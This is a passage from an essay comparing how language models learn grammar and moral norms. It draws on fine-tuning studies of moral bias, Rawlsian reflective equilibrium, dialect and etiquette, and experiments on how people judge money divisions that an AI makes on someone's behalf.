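Critics also point to "impossible languages", which could work for communication but couldn't be learned naturally by children. In 2023 Andrea Moro and colleagues argued that language models can learn these just as well as human languages, and so reveal little about what is special to human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged this in 2024, when they found that models learned languages with human-like rules better than artificial ones, such as English with every sentence reversed.

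This reply creates a difficulty, because if models favor human-like languages, they may have the kind of bias they must lack to count as evidence against innateness. Dupre answers that the preference might come from general limits on finding and compressing patterns, rather than from anything specific to language. A moral version of the test would need a moral code that no child could learn. Such a code is harder to think of than a reversed sentence, since moral codes have varied so much.

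### Moral verdicts before and after further training

Experiments on norms have mostly changed what a model learns after pretraining, rather than the pretraining text. In *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024) tested 15 older models, from BERT to the first Llama. They gave the models phrases with a gap, such as "It is … to neglect children", and compared the probabilities of positive and negative words filling it. The norms came from American crowd workers, and each appeared in nine wordings.

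The researchers then trained the models further on one of four tasks and repeated the test. The last column shows how often two wordings of the same norm got opposite verdicts.

| Further training | Agreement with the American norms | Contradictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 77% | 21% |
| Applying the same norms | 83% | 17% |
| Applying reversed norms | 64% | 27% |
| Detecting hate speech | 74% | 22% |
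| Recognizing plausible continuations of everyday scenes | 67% | 25% |

The first row is evidence for the learning claim, because these models had learned only to predict text. But the last row shows that their verdicts shifted easily. Learning which everyday scenes make sense, a task that isn't about morality, lowered agreement nearly as much as training on reversed norms did. It would help to test the models' grammar before and after the same training. If their grammar held steady while their moral verdicts changed, they had probably learned the grammar more firmly than the norms.

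An earlier study, *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* (Kiehne, Kroll and Balke, 2022), looked more closely at reversed norms. The researchers trained models to say whether an action was moral by a given norm. In the reversed version, "It's rude to laugh at others" might become "It's nice to laugh at others", and the correct answers switched too. The best model scored 94% after training on ordinary norms and 93% after training on reversed ones.

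This may not show that models adopt unusual norms as readily as common ones, because a model could also get the reversed items right by judging each action in the ordinary way and giving the opposite answer. The 2024 results suggest that something like this can happen. After training on reversed norms, a model called ALBERT got 93% on that task but still agreed with the original norms 80% of the time in the separate test, so the training changed its verdicts mainly on the task itself. GPT-2's verdicts changed in the separate test too, where its agreement with the original norms fell from 79% to 35%.

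The 2022 study also found that models often answered without using the norm they were given. After training on ordinary norms, the larger version of BERT got only 19% right on reversed ones, where guessing would get 50%. It mostly answered as though the ordinary norm still applied, so it had learned particular verdicts better than how to apply a stated rule.

When Kiehne and colleagues trained models on ordinary, reversed and permissive norms together, pretrained models got 78% to 93% right. Models without pretraining called every action moral. This doesn't show that pretraining taught models about morality, since models without pretraining don't know English either, and that alone may explain the difference.

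These were small models learning narrow tasks, and the post-training of a chatbot is far more extensive. The results show that later training can change moral verdicts, but not how much of a current chatbot's morality comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Researchers could estimate that by asking versions of one model, saved throughout both stages, the same moral questions. The OLMo study tracked only the detection of moral content during pretraining.

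### How text shows grammar and how it shows norms

Every well-formed sentence is an example of grammar, whatever it is about. "The clerk took the money" shows a learner where an article goes and what the past tense of "take" is, but not whether the clerk did anything wrong. The learner may find that out from the next sentence, if the clerk loses her job or her manager thanks her, but the story may never make it clear.

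Writers can leave a norm unstated because readers already know it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition* that the wording of a moral situation often contains no cue to the principle behind it. The rule against hurting others might forbid both pushing a child in a playground and emotional abuse in a marriage, but descriptions of the two may share hardly any words.

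In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes morality harder to learn. They trained BERT to label situations by moral concern. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong under authority. They also trained it to tell positive from negative film reviews. As the number of examples grew, accuracy on the reviews approached 100%, but accuracy on the moral labels hardly improved in one dataset and not at all in the other, even with about 200,000 examples. The researchers conclude that models handle new moral situations mainly when these resemble ones they have learned.

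But we can learn little about grammar from the comparison with film reviews, and the moral labels may be unreliable. In one of the two datasets, all the annotators agreed on only 26% of the samples. Training cannot teach a model to predict labels that people assign inconsistently. It is also harder to name the concern behind a verdict than to reach the verdict, as the trolley experiments showed with people.

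Spelling out what writers usually leave unsaid does seem to help. In their work on pragmatic inference, Liu and colleagues added explanations of an action's consequences and why they matter morally. With 5,000 training examples, a small Llama model's average accuracy at naming moral concerns rose from 57% to 85%. But the explanations came from a larger model that was given the correct labels, so the gain doesn't show what the small model could have worked out from ordinary text.

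Text is better for learning norms than grammar in one respect, because it contains more direct evidence of what is forbidden. Books rarely include an ungrammatical sentence and point out the mistake, but they often describe people who do wrong and are blamed or suffer for it.

Silence is harder to interpret. Novels rarely show anyone being condemned for eating soup with a spoon or for licking a stranger's phone. Eating soup with a spoon is acceptable, while hardly anyone would think of licking a stranger's phone. By the size principle, silence is a sign that an act is allowed, but only if people would have mentioned violations. Norms that everyone obeys may therefore leave the least evidence in text.

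The other difference is that developers use post-training to teach chatbots moral answers, but have little need to teach them grammar, such as putting "the" before "book". A chatbot's good grammar is therefore fair evidence of what text alone can teach, but its good moral answers are not. Testing models before post-training avoids this problem, as long as their training text predates the moral advice that chatbots have added to the web.

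### Removing a norm

The method that Misra and Mahowald used on "a beautiful five days" could also test how models learn norms. A researcher might choose the norm against reading other people's diaries and train several models, each on text with different passages missing:

| Passages removed | What the model's verdict would test |
|---|---|
| None | Whether a model of this size learns the norm at all |
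| Reading other people's diaries | Whether it can infer the norm from other norms |
| Diaries, and opening other people's letters | Whether it relies on cases with similar wording |
| Diaries, and listening at doors | Whether it relies on cases with the same reason but different wording |
| Diaries, and an equal amount of unrelated text | Whether losing any text has the same effect |

The researcher would then compare how strongly each model favors "wrong" over "fine" after "Reading your sister's diary while she is out is" and after the same words with "diary" changed to "newspaper".

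The third and fourth rows would test Liu and colleagues' claim that models depend on similar situations. If removing the letters weakened the verdict but removing the eavesdropping didn't, the model was probably relying on the resemblance between reading a diary and reading a letter. If both removals weakened the verdict, the model more likely connected the cases through something like privacy.

Finding the passages would be the hardest part. A computer can search for the fixed pattern in "a beautiful five days," but a norm has no such pattern. A novelist might write, "He knew things she had told no one, and the little lock was broken." Removing every passage that contains "diary" would miss this one and also leave the model without a clear idea of what a diary is. The researcher would need people or another model to find the passages, and to estimate how many they had missed.

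A model trained on 100 million words might also be too weak to make moral judgments, which is why the first row is necessary. If the model in that row learned the norm and the model without diary passages didn't, the missing text would be the likely reason, but a child might still infer the norm with the help of tone of voice and a sister's angry face. If the model without diary passages did judge reading the diary to be wrong, it would have learned the norm from related cases, without any examples of it, much as Misra and Mahowald's models learned their construction.

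## How moral norms differ from rules of grammar

If the experiment with the diaries worked, it would show how a model came to judge that reading a sister's diary is wrong, but not that the judgment is right. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer based their main objection to Rawls on this difference between explaining a judgment and justifying it. Although speakers' settled usage makes a sentence grammatical, a community's settled approval doesn't make an act right.

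Hare thought that someone who only describes a community's moral judgments is doing anthropology rather than moral philosophy. Singer argued in 1974 that if a moral theory were valid because it matched people's considered judgments, two societies with opposite judgments could each have a valid theory.

In the *Canterbury Tales*, Chaucer wrote of the Knight that "He nevere yet no vileynye ne sayde", with three negatives in one clause. A modern editor would correct the sentence, but nobody thinks Chaucer made a mistake, because people spoke like that in the 14th century. Opinion about slavery has also changed a great deal, but most people believe that the slaveholders were wrong at the time, no matter how many of their neighbors agreed with them.

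A survey about slavery in a slaveholding town would have produced different average ratings if it had included the enslaved people, which is one reason to ask whose ratings a test uses. But slavery would still have been wrong if slaveholders had outnumbered enslaved people in the survey.

### Describing a sense of justice and justifying it

In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) replies that Rawls was working on two problems, finding the principles that account for people's moral judgments and determining which principles are justified. The comparison with grammar belongs to the first problem. For the second, Rawls argued separately that people would choose his principles in the original position, where nobody knows what place in society they will have.

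In a 1975 article, Rawls wrote that people who study their own moral sense must separate their role as observers from their role as people with moral views. A historian can keep these roles apart when studying other people's views, for example by working out which principles led planters to call one whipping fair and another cruel, without accepting any of those principles.

This reply defends research into moral psychology against Hare's and Singer's objection, but only by giving up the correctness claim. If describing people's moral judgments and justifying them are separate tasks, a model that matches those judgments has at best described them.

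Mikhail adds that the same principles could in theory solve both problems. Rawls hoped that his principles of justice would describe people's sense of justice and also be the ones rational people would choose. He cited the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had argued that there is no sharp line between justifying inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from past cases) and describing how people ordinarily do it. But Mikhail warns against applying Goodman's point to morality without qualification. He finds no clear counterpart in linguistics to Rawls's requirement of rational choice, since linguists don't ask whether rational people would choose to put the article before the noun.

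### How judgments and principles correct each other

Rawls called the goal of moral reasoning reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has adjusted each in light of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the search for this state the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

The process normally starts with judgments that people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. A slaveholder's approval of slavery doesn't meet these conditions because he profits from it. But a neighbor who owned no slaves might approve too, and the conditions wouldn't exclude her judgment.

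Comparing the judgment with a principle might still change her mind. Abraham Lincoln sketched an argument of this kind in a private note, probably in 1854. Suppose someone defends slavery on the principle that people with lighter skin may enslave people with darker skin. By that principle, the first person he meets with lighter skin than his own may enslave him. If he appeals to intelligence instead, anyone more intelligent may enslave him. Unless he accepts one of these results, he must find another principle or give up his judgment about slavery.

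In other cases the principle is what should change. Rawls thought people could be more certain that racial discrimination is unjust than they are of any general theory, so they would have reason to doubt a theory that permitted it. But he called even such convictions "provisional fixed points", because a good enough argument could in principle overturn them.

Rawls distinguished a narrow and a wide form of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person makes her existing judgments more consistent. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and her sense of justice may change radically. Norman Daniels argued in *On some methods of ethics and linguistics* (1980) that the narrow form closely resembles what linguists do, but that moral philosophers need the wide form, which has no close counterpart in linguistics. If a linguist's rule allows "Frank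 is more foolish than Joe's", which speakers reject, she has to change the rule rather than the speakers' judgments.

Mikhail objects that Daniels reached this conclusion partly by redefining the wide form so that it no longer concerns human psychology. On Mikhail's reading, Rawls meant both forms to reveal the structure of people's moral sense. Even if Mikhail is right, the contrast with linguistics remains, because Rawls also allowed argument to overturn people's judgments.

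Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, however. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that initial confidence in a belief is no reason to think it is true, so a person might end up with a coherent fiction. For example, a fanatical slaveholder could keep his judgments and principles consistent by answering Lincoln that a paler man would be entitled to enslave him.

T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that someone can follow it conscientiously and still hold unjustified principles. He suggests finding where two people's reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there. Critics of the fanatic can use this approach to challenge his reasoning, but they may not convince him.

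Reflective equilibrium therefore answers Hare and Singer only in part. It explains how people's judgments can count as evidence without being the final authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions that start from surveys or interviews with the public. In one study of social disadvantage, the researchers discussed their theory with disadvantaged people and their service providers, and revised it in response. A test of a model's moral views could likewise start from a survey average, which may later be revised in response to argument.

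### Arguments that overturn a verdict

A good reason can change a moral judgment as well as support it, and an explanation can change a judgment about grammar too. Someone who rejects "The letter that the clerk that the firm hired lost was mine" may accept it after hearing who hired whom and who lost what. But the explanation only shows that the sentence follows rules the listener already uses. To accept Lincoln's argument, however, a listener has to give up a judgment that he and all his neighbors may have been sure of.

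In 2005, Singer used a similarly ambitious argument against common judgments about trolley problems. He suggested that people react more strongly to pushing a man off a footbridge than to throwing a switch because their ancestors faced violence at close quarters for most of human evolution, while killing someone with a railway switch became possible only recently. Singer saw no moral significance in how old a method of killing is, and he concluded that philosophers should stop giving such judgments a central role in ethics.

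Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that people can take Singer's evolutionary theory into account and then revise or keep their judgments. They can do the same with other evidence of bias. In 2015, for example, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect.

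Singer's argument would not work for grammar, whatever its merits in ethics. Even if evolution explained why English speakers reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", the sentence would still be ungrammatical.

### Wrong even where it is allowed

Turiel's questions about hitting and pajamas suggest another difference. Permission or a change of place can excuse wearing pajamas but not hitting. Grammar fits neither pattern, because its rules depend on the community but no single person can change them by decree. A principal who gave pupils permission to say "book the" wouldn't make it English. But Danish does put the definite article at the end of the noun, so "bog" means "book" and "bogen" means "the book".

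Critics besides Shweder and Haidt have found that moral judgments don't always fit the pattern. In a 2007 study by Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues, participants judged a ship's officer who whipped a sailor for being drunk on duty. They were much more likely to accept the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was common and legal, than today. Their judgments of a clearly harmful act therefore depended on time and local custom.

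A defender of Turiel could reply that his theory concerns unjust harm, and that the participants may have seen the whipping as deserved punishment. This may save the theory, but the questions would no longer be a simple test, because the researcher would first have to know which harms people consider unjust.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes a version of the test for AI. A researcher would train a model on ordinary judgments about both morals and conventions, then train it again on the same cases with the judgments reversed. A good model's judgments should change about what to wear to a meeting but not about hitting people with a bat. Olson wants to avoid models whose moral beliefs are true only because their training data happened to be good. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had no such protection, learned from Twitter users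 in 2016 and was repeating their abuse within a day.

When Kiehne and colleagues trained models on reversed norms, some models' verdicts changed much more than others'. But those experiments didn't separate moral norms from conventional ones, so they can't show whether any of the models would pass.

Olson's test also needs someone to decide in advance which norms are moral. Olson classes a boy entering a girls' bathroom as a merely conventional offense, which many people would dispute. Resistance to new training isn't always good, either. A model that had firmly learned a slaveholding society's principles would keep them even when trained on abolitionist writing. Olson would therefore ground a model's judgments in a few very general principles, such as the worth of a human being, but acknowledges that this gives special authority to whoever writes those principles into the model.

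### Blame for bad grammar

Hitting someone usually brings blame, whereas using the wrong verb form brings a correction at most. But people sometimes moralize about language too. *The Decline of Grammar* (Nunberg, 1983) quotes the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold's complaint that lapses in language "confirm us in habits of wilfulness and eccentricity". According to PBS's *what speech do we like best?*, most of the great moralists since the 18th century have written about language, and many treated mastering polite prose as a moral accomplishment.

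Looking down on a dialect can hurt the people who speak it. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum estimates in *Rules of Grammar* that perhaps half a billion people say "I don't want no onions" to mean that they want none, much as Chaucer might have. A teacher who tells them this is incorrect in Standard English is right, but they may well hear that people who speak differently are better than they are. Pullum calls treating one dialect as superior "dialect chauvinism" and argues that nothing in the rules of grammar requires it.

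People can also break a social norm without being blamed. In the survey by Rai and colleagues, people expected most strangers to do nothing in response. The amount of blame an act attracts is therefore a poor guide to what kind of norm it breaks. Whether the blame is deserved matters more. A child who learned to say "I don't want no onions" from her parents doesn't deserve blame for it. If everyone stopped looking down on her, the sentence would still be incorrect in Standard English, but nobody would lose anything, whereas children would lose some of their protection if people stopped blaming parents who beat them.

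### Dialects and moral disagreement

Pullum compares dialects to the different ways computer programs interpret arithmetic. In Microsoft Excel, 4^3^2 gives 4,096, because the program calculates 4^3 first. Google calculates 3^2 first and gives 262,144. The programs differ only in how they interpret the notation, so a user can get the same answer from both by adding parentheses. Similarly, "I don't want no onions" has different meanings in different dialects, and once a listener knows which dialect the speaker is using, no disagreement remains.

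Translation doesn't settle a moral disagreement in this way. Someone who defends slavery and someone who condemns it can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. They may also have to live under the same law, which must either allow slavery or forbid it.

Some moral differences are more like differences between dialects. Societies that disagree about whether to hire a brother may each have arrangements that work reasonably well. Scanlon argues that two people who have reasoned equally well but reached different conclusions may both be justified in their beliefs. He sees this as a reason to accept more than one reasonable view, but not as proof that all views are equally good.

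This is plausible for how much to favor relatives, and even more so for most of the everyday behavior in the survey of 90 societies. It is much less plausible for slavery, because the slaveholders' different view harms the people they enslave, whereas speakers of one dialect are not harmed when their neighbors use double negatives.

### Whether grammar tells anyone what to do

Some of these contrasts might suggest that rules of grammar aren't norms. Chomsky treats a person's grammar as a biological fact about the brain, and a brain state can't be correct or incorrect. Pullum thinks this leaves out correctness, which is essential to grammar. He imagines someone writing that Watergate was a disaster "from which" Nixon's second term would never recover "from". A reader might understand the sentence without noticing the extra "from". A complete account of both brains would explain why the writer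 made the slip and why the reader missed it, but the sentence would still be wrong.

Pullum argues that a grammar has to set a standard of correctness, because otherwise it would be useless to foreign learners, who want to know what it is right to say. But such a standard doesn't oblige anyone to meet it. Chomsky pointed out that the rules of a person's language entail nothing about what that person ought to do. An actor may need to speak badly for a part, and a spy may need to hide that she is a native speaker.

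Pullum also draws on the philosopher Alan Millar, who argues that someone who takes part in a practice is subject to its rules but may have good reason to withdraw from it. The rules of chess limit how a king can move, but they don't oblige anyone to finish the game. Similarly, the grammarian George Curme stated the rule against split infinitives so that he could find good writers who broke it. He sided with those writers against the people who told others to avoid split infinitives.

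Morality seems harder to opt out of than grammar, because moral rules apply even to people who reject them. A thief who announces that he has given up morality is still doing wrong when he steals. But the philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that etiquette is similar, so this feature doesn't distinguish the two. A guest who insults the cook is rude even if he doesn't care about manners.

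Moral norms and manners differ more clearly when they conflict. If a guest is choking, interrupting the host's speech to help is rude, but almost everyone would think it was right and would not accept good manners as an excuse for letting the guest choke.

Grammatical requirements can conflict, as moral ones can. In "Either I or my brother … responsible", "am" doesn't suit "my brother", "is" doesn't suit "I", and "are" suits neither. Pullum uses this to argue that a grammar is a set of separate requirements, which a sentence can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Similarly, a woman who has promised to attend two weddings on the same afternoon can't keep both promises. But the speaker can avoid the conflict by saying "One of us is responsible", while the woman must disappoint someone.

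### Norms as patterns of approval

The contrasts between grammar and morality mostly depend on the assumption that being right is more than being approved of. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain norms without this assumption in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They consider a behavior a norm if a widespread, customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is customary if people repeat it because of precedent.

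This brings morality much closer to grammar. Leibo and colleagues describe standards of appropriateness as dependent on context, often arbitrary, largely automatic and always changing, which is also true of grammar. One person acting alone can't change English or how strangers should treat one another. People also follow some norms they can't put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. And if approval and disapproval make a norm, a child or a language model could learn it from other people's reactions.

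A political argument also supports the theory. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies function even though their members have conflicting aims and will never agree on all of them. A shared sense of what is appropriate helps people settle or avoid conflicts without first agreeing on what is ultimately good. The researchers therefore distrust attempts to align AI with a single set of values, since one group might end up imposing its values on everyone else. Because of that risk, anyone who says the majority is wrong about morality has to explain who gets to correct it.

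Slavery needn't refute this view. People who hold it could say that abolition was a change in what people approved of, and that abolitionists won by making slavery shameful. They could add that people who condemn slaveholders today are applying today's norms to the past.

Defining a moral norm as what most people approve of doesn't explain what the first abolitionists were right about. Most of their neighbors disapproved of helping fugitives from slavery, so by this definition the norm was against helping them. The abolitionists knew that and argued that the norm was wrong. If approval were all that mattered, they would have been mistaken until they had persuaded enough people.

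Leibo and colleagues accept that a sense of appropriateness can stabilize bad behavior. Since the community approves of that behavior, "bad" can't mean "disapproved of", but it might mean harmful to the community's flourishing, which they think a shared sense of appropriateness usually promotes. Flourishing is then the standard, and a majority can be wrong about it, especially if it ignores some of the people living in the community. The theory is much more convincing as an account of how norms work than as a way to decide which norms to keep.

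### When an AI divides the money

If norms depend on context, they may also depend on who is acting. Leibo and colleagues note that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently, even if both run on the same technology. In 2025 experiments published in 2026, Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people apply the same norms to a person and to an AI acting for a person.

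In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated 11 ways of dividing £10 with a stranger. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and the rest read that the person had left the choice to a large language model. Participants played Krupka and Weber's matching game, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would find appropriate.

Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But the model got lower ratings than the person for 8 of the 11 divisions, from giving the stranger nothing to giving £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest difference was 0.21, for giving £4, and the difference for an equal split was 0.20. There was no clear difference when the stranger got £8 or more. When the model was choosing, nearly twice as many people considered it most appropriate to give away all £10 as when a person was choosing.

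Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may see a low offer from a model as exploitation, since someone can use a machine to avoid blame for being selfish. This doesn't easily explain the lower rating for an equal split, which exploits nobody. Some participants may have disapproved of leaving the decision to a machine at all.

The second experiment suggests that people don't object to every kind of delegation. In it, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer, which would leave both sides with nothing. Overall, they rated a rejection by a model acting for someone much the same as a rejection by a person. People seem willing to let a model enforce fairness on their behalf. However, the two experiments are hard to compare directly because they used different games in different countries.

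Participants rated a person's rejection of an offer as more appropriate overall when the model had made the offer than when another person had. The difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. Turning down a generous offer from a person may seem ungrateful, and people may feel they owe a machine less gratitude.

These differences are small and concern only money, but they show that a model could perfectly predict how people rate one another's behavior and still be wrong about how they would rate its own. A researcher can test for this with a kind of minimal pair that keeps the act the same and changes only whether a person or an AI performs it. This change would rarely matter in grammar, since "book the" is wrong whether a person or an AI writes it.

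The ratings also can't show whether people are right to judge an AI more strictly. People might have a good reason, such as the difficulty of holding a machine responsible, or they might simply dislike machines. Answering that question requires arguments about responsibility and fairness.

### What averaged ratings can establish

Etiquette falls between grammar and morality. Like grammar, it depends on what a community accepts, but people can be wrong about what that is. For example, everyone in an office may wrongly believe that the others object to leaving at five.

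| | Grammar | Etiquette | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a verdict correct | The settled usage of people who speak that language or dialect | What a group expects of a particular kind of person, or of an AI, in a particular setting | Philosophers disagree, but approval alone doesn't seem to be enough |
| Whether a majority can be wrong | Yes about a confusing sentence, but not about its own settled usage | Yes about what others expect, but hardly about what it expects itself | Yes, even when everyone understands the case and agrees |
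| What averaged ratings can establish | How natural a sentence sounds, which is evidence of the rules | What the group finds appropriate, if the survey asks the right people about the right kind of actor | What people believe is right, which argument may then support or overturn |
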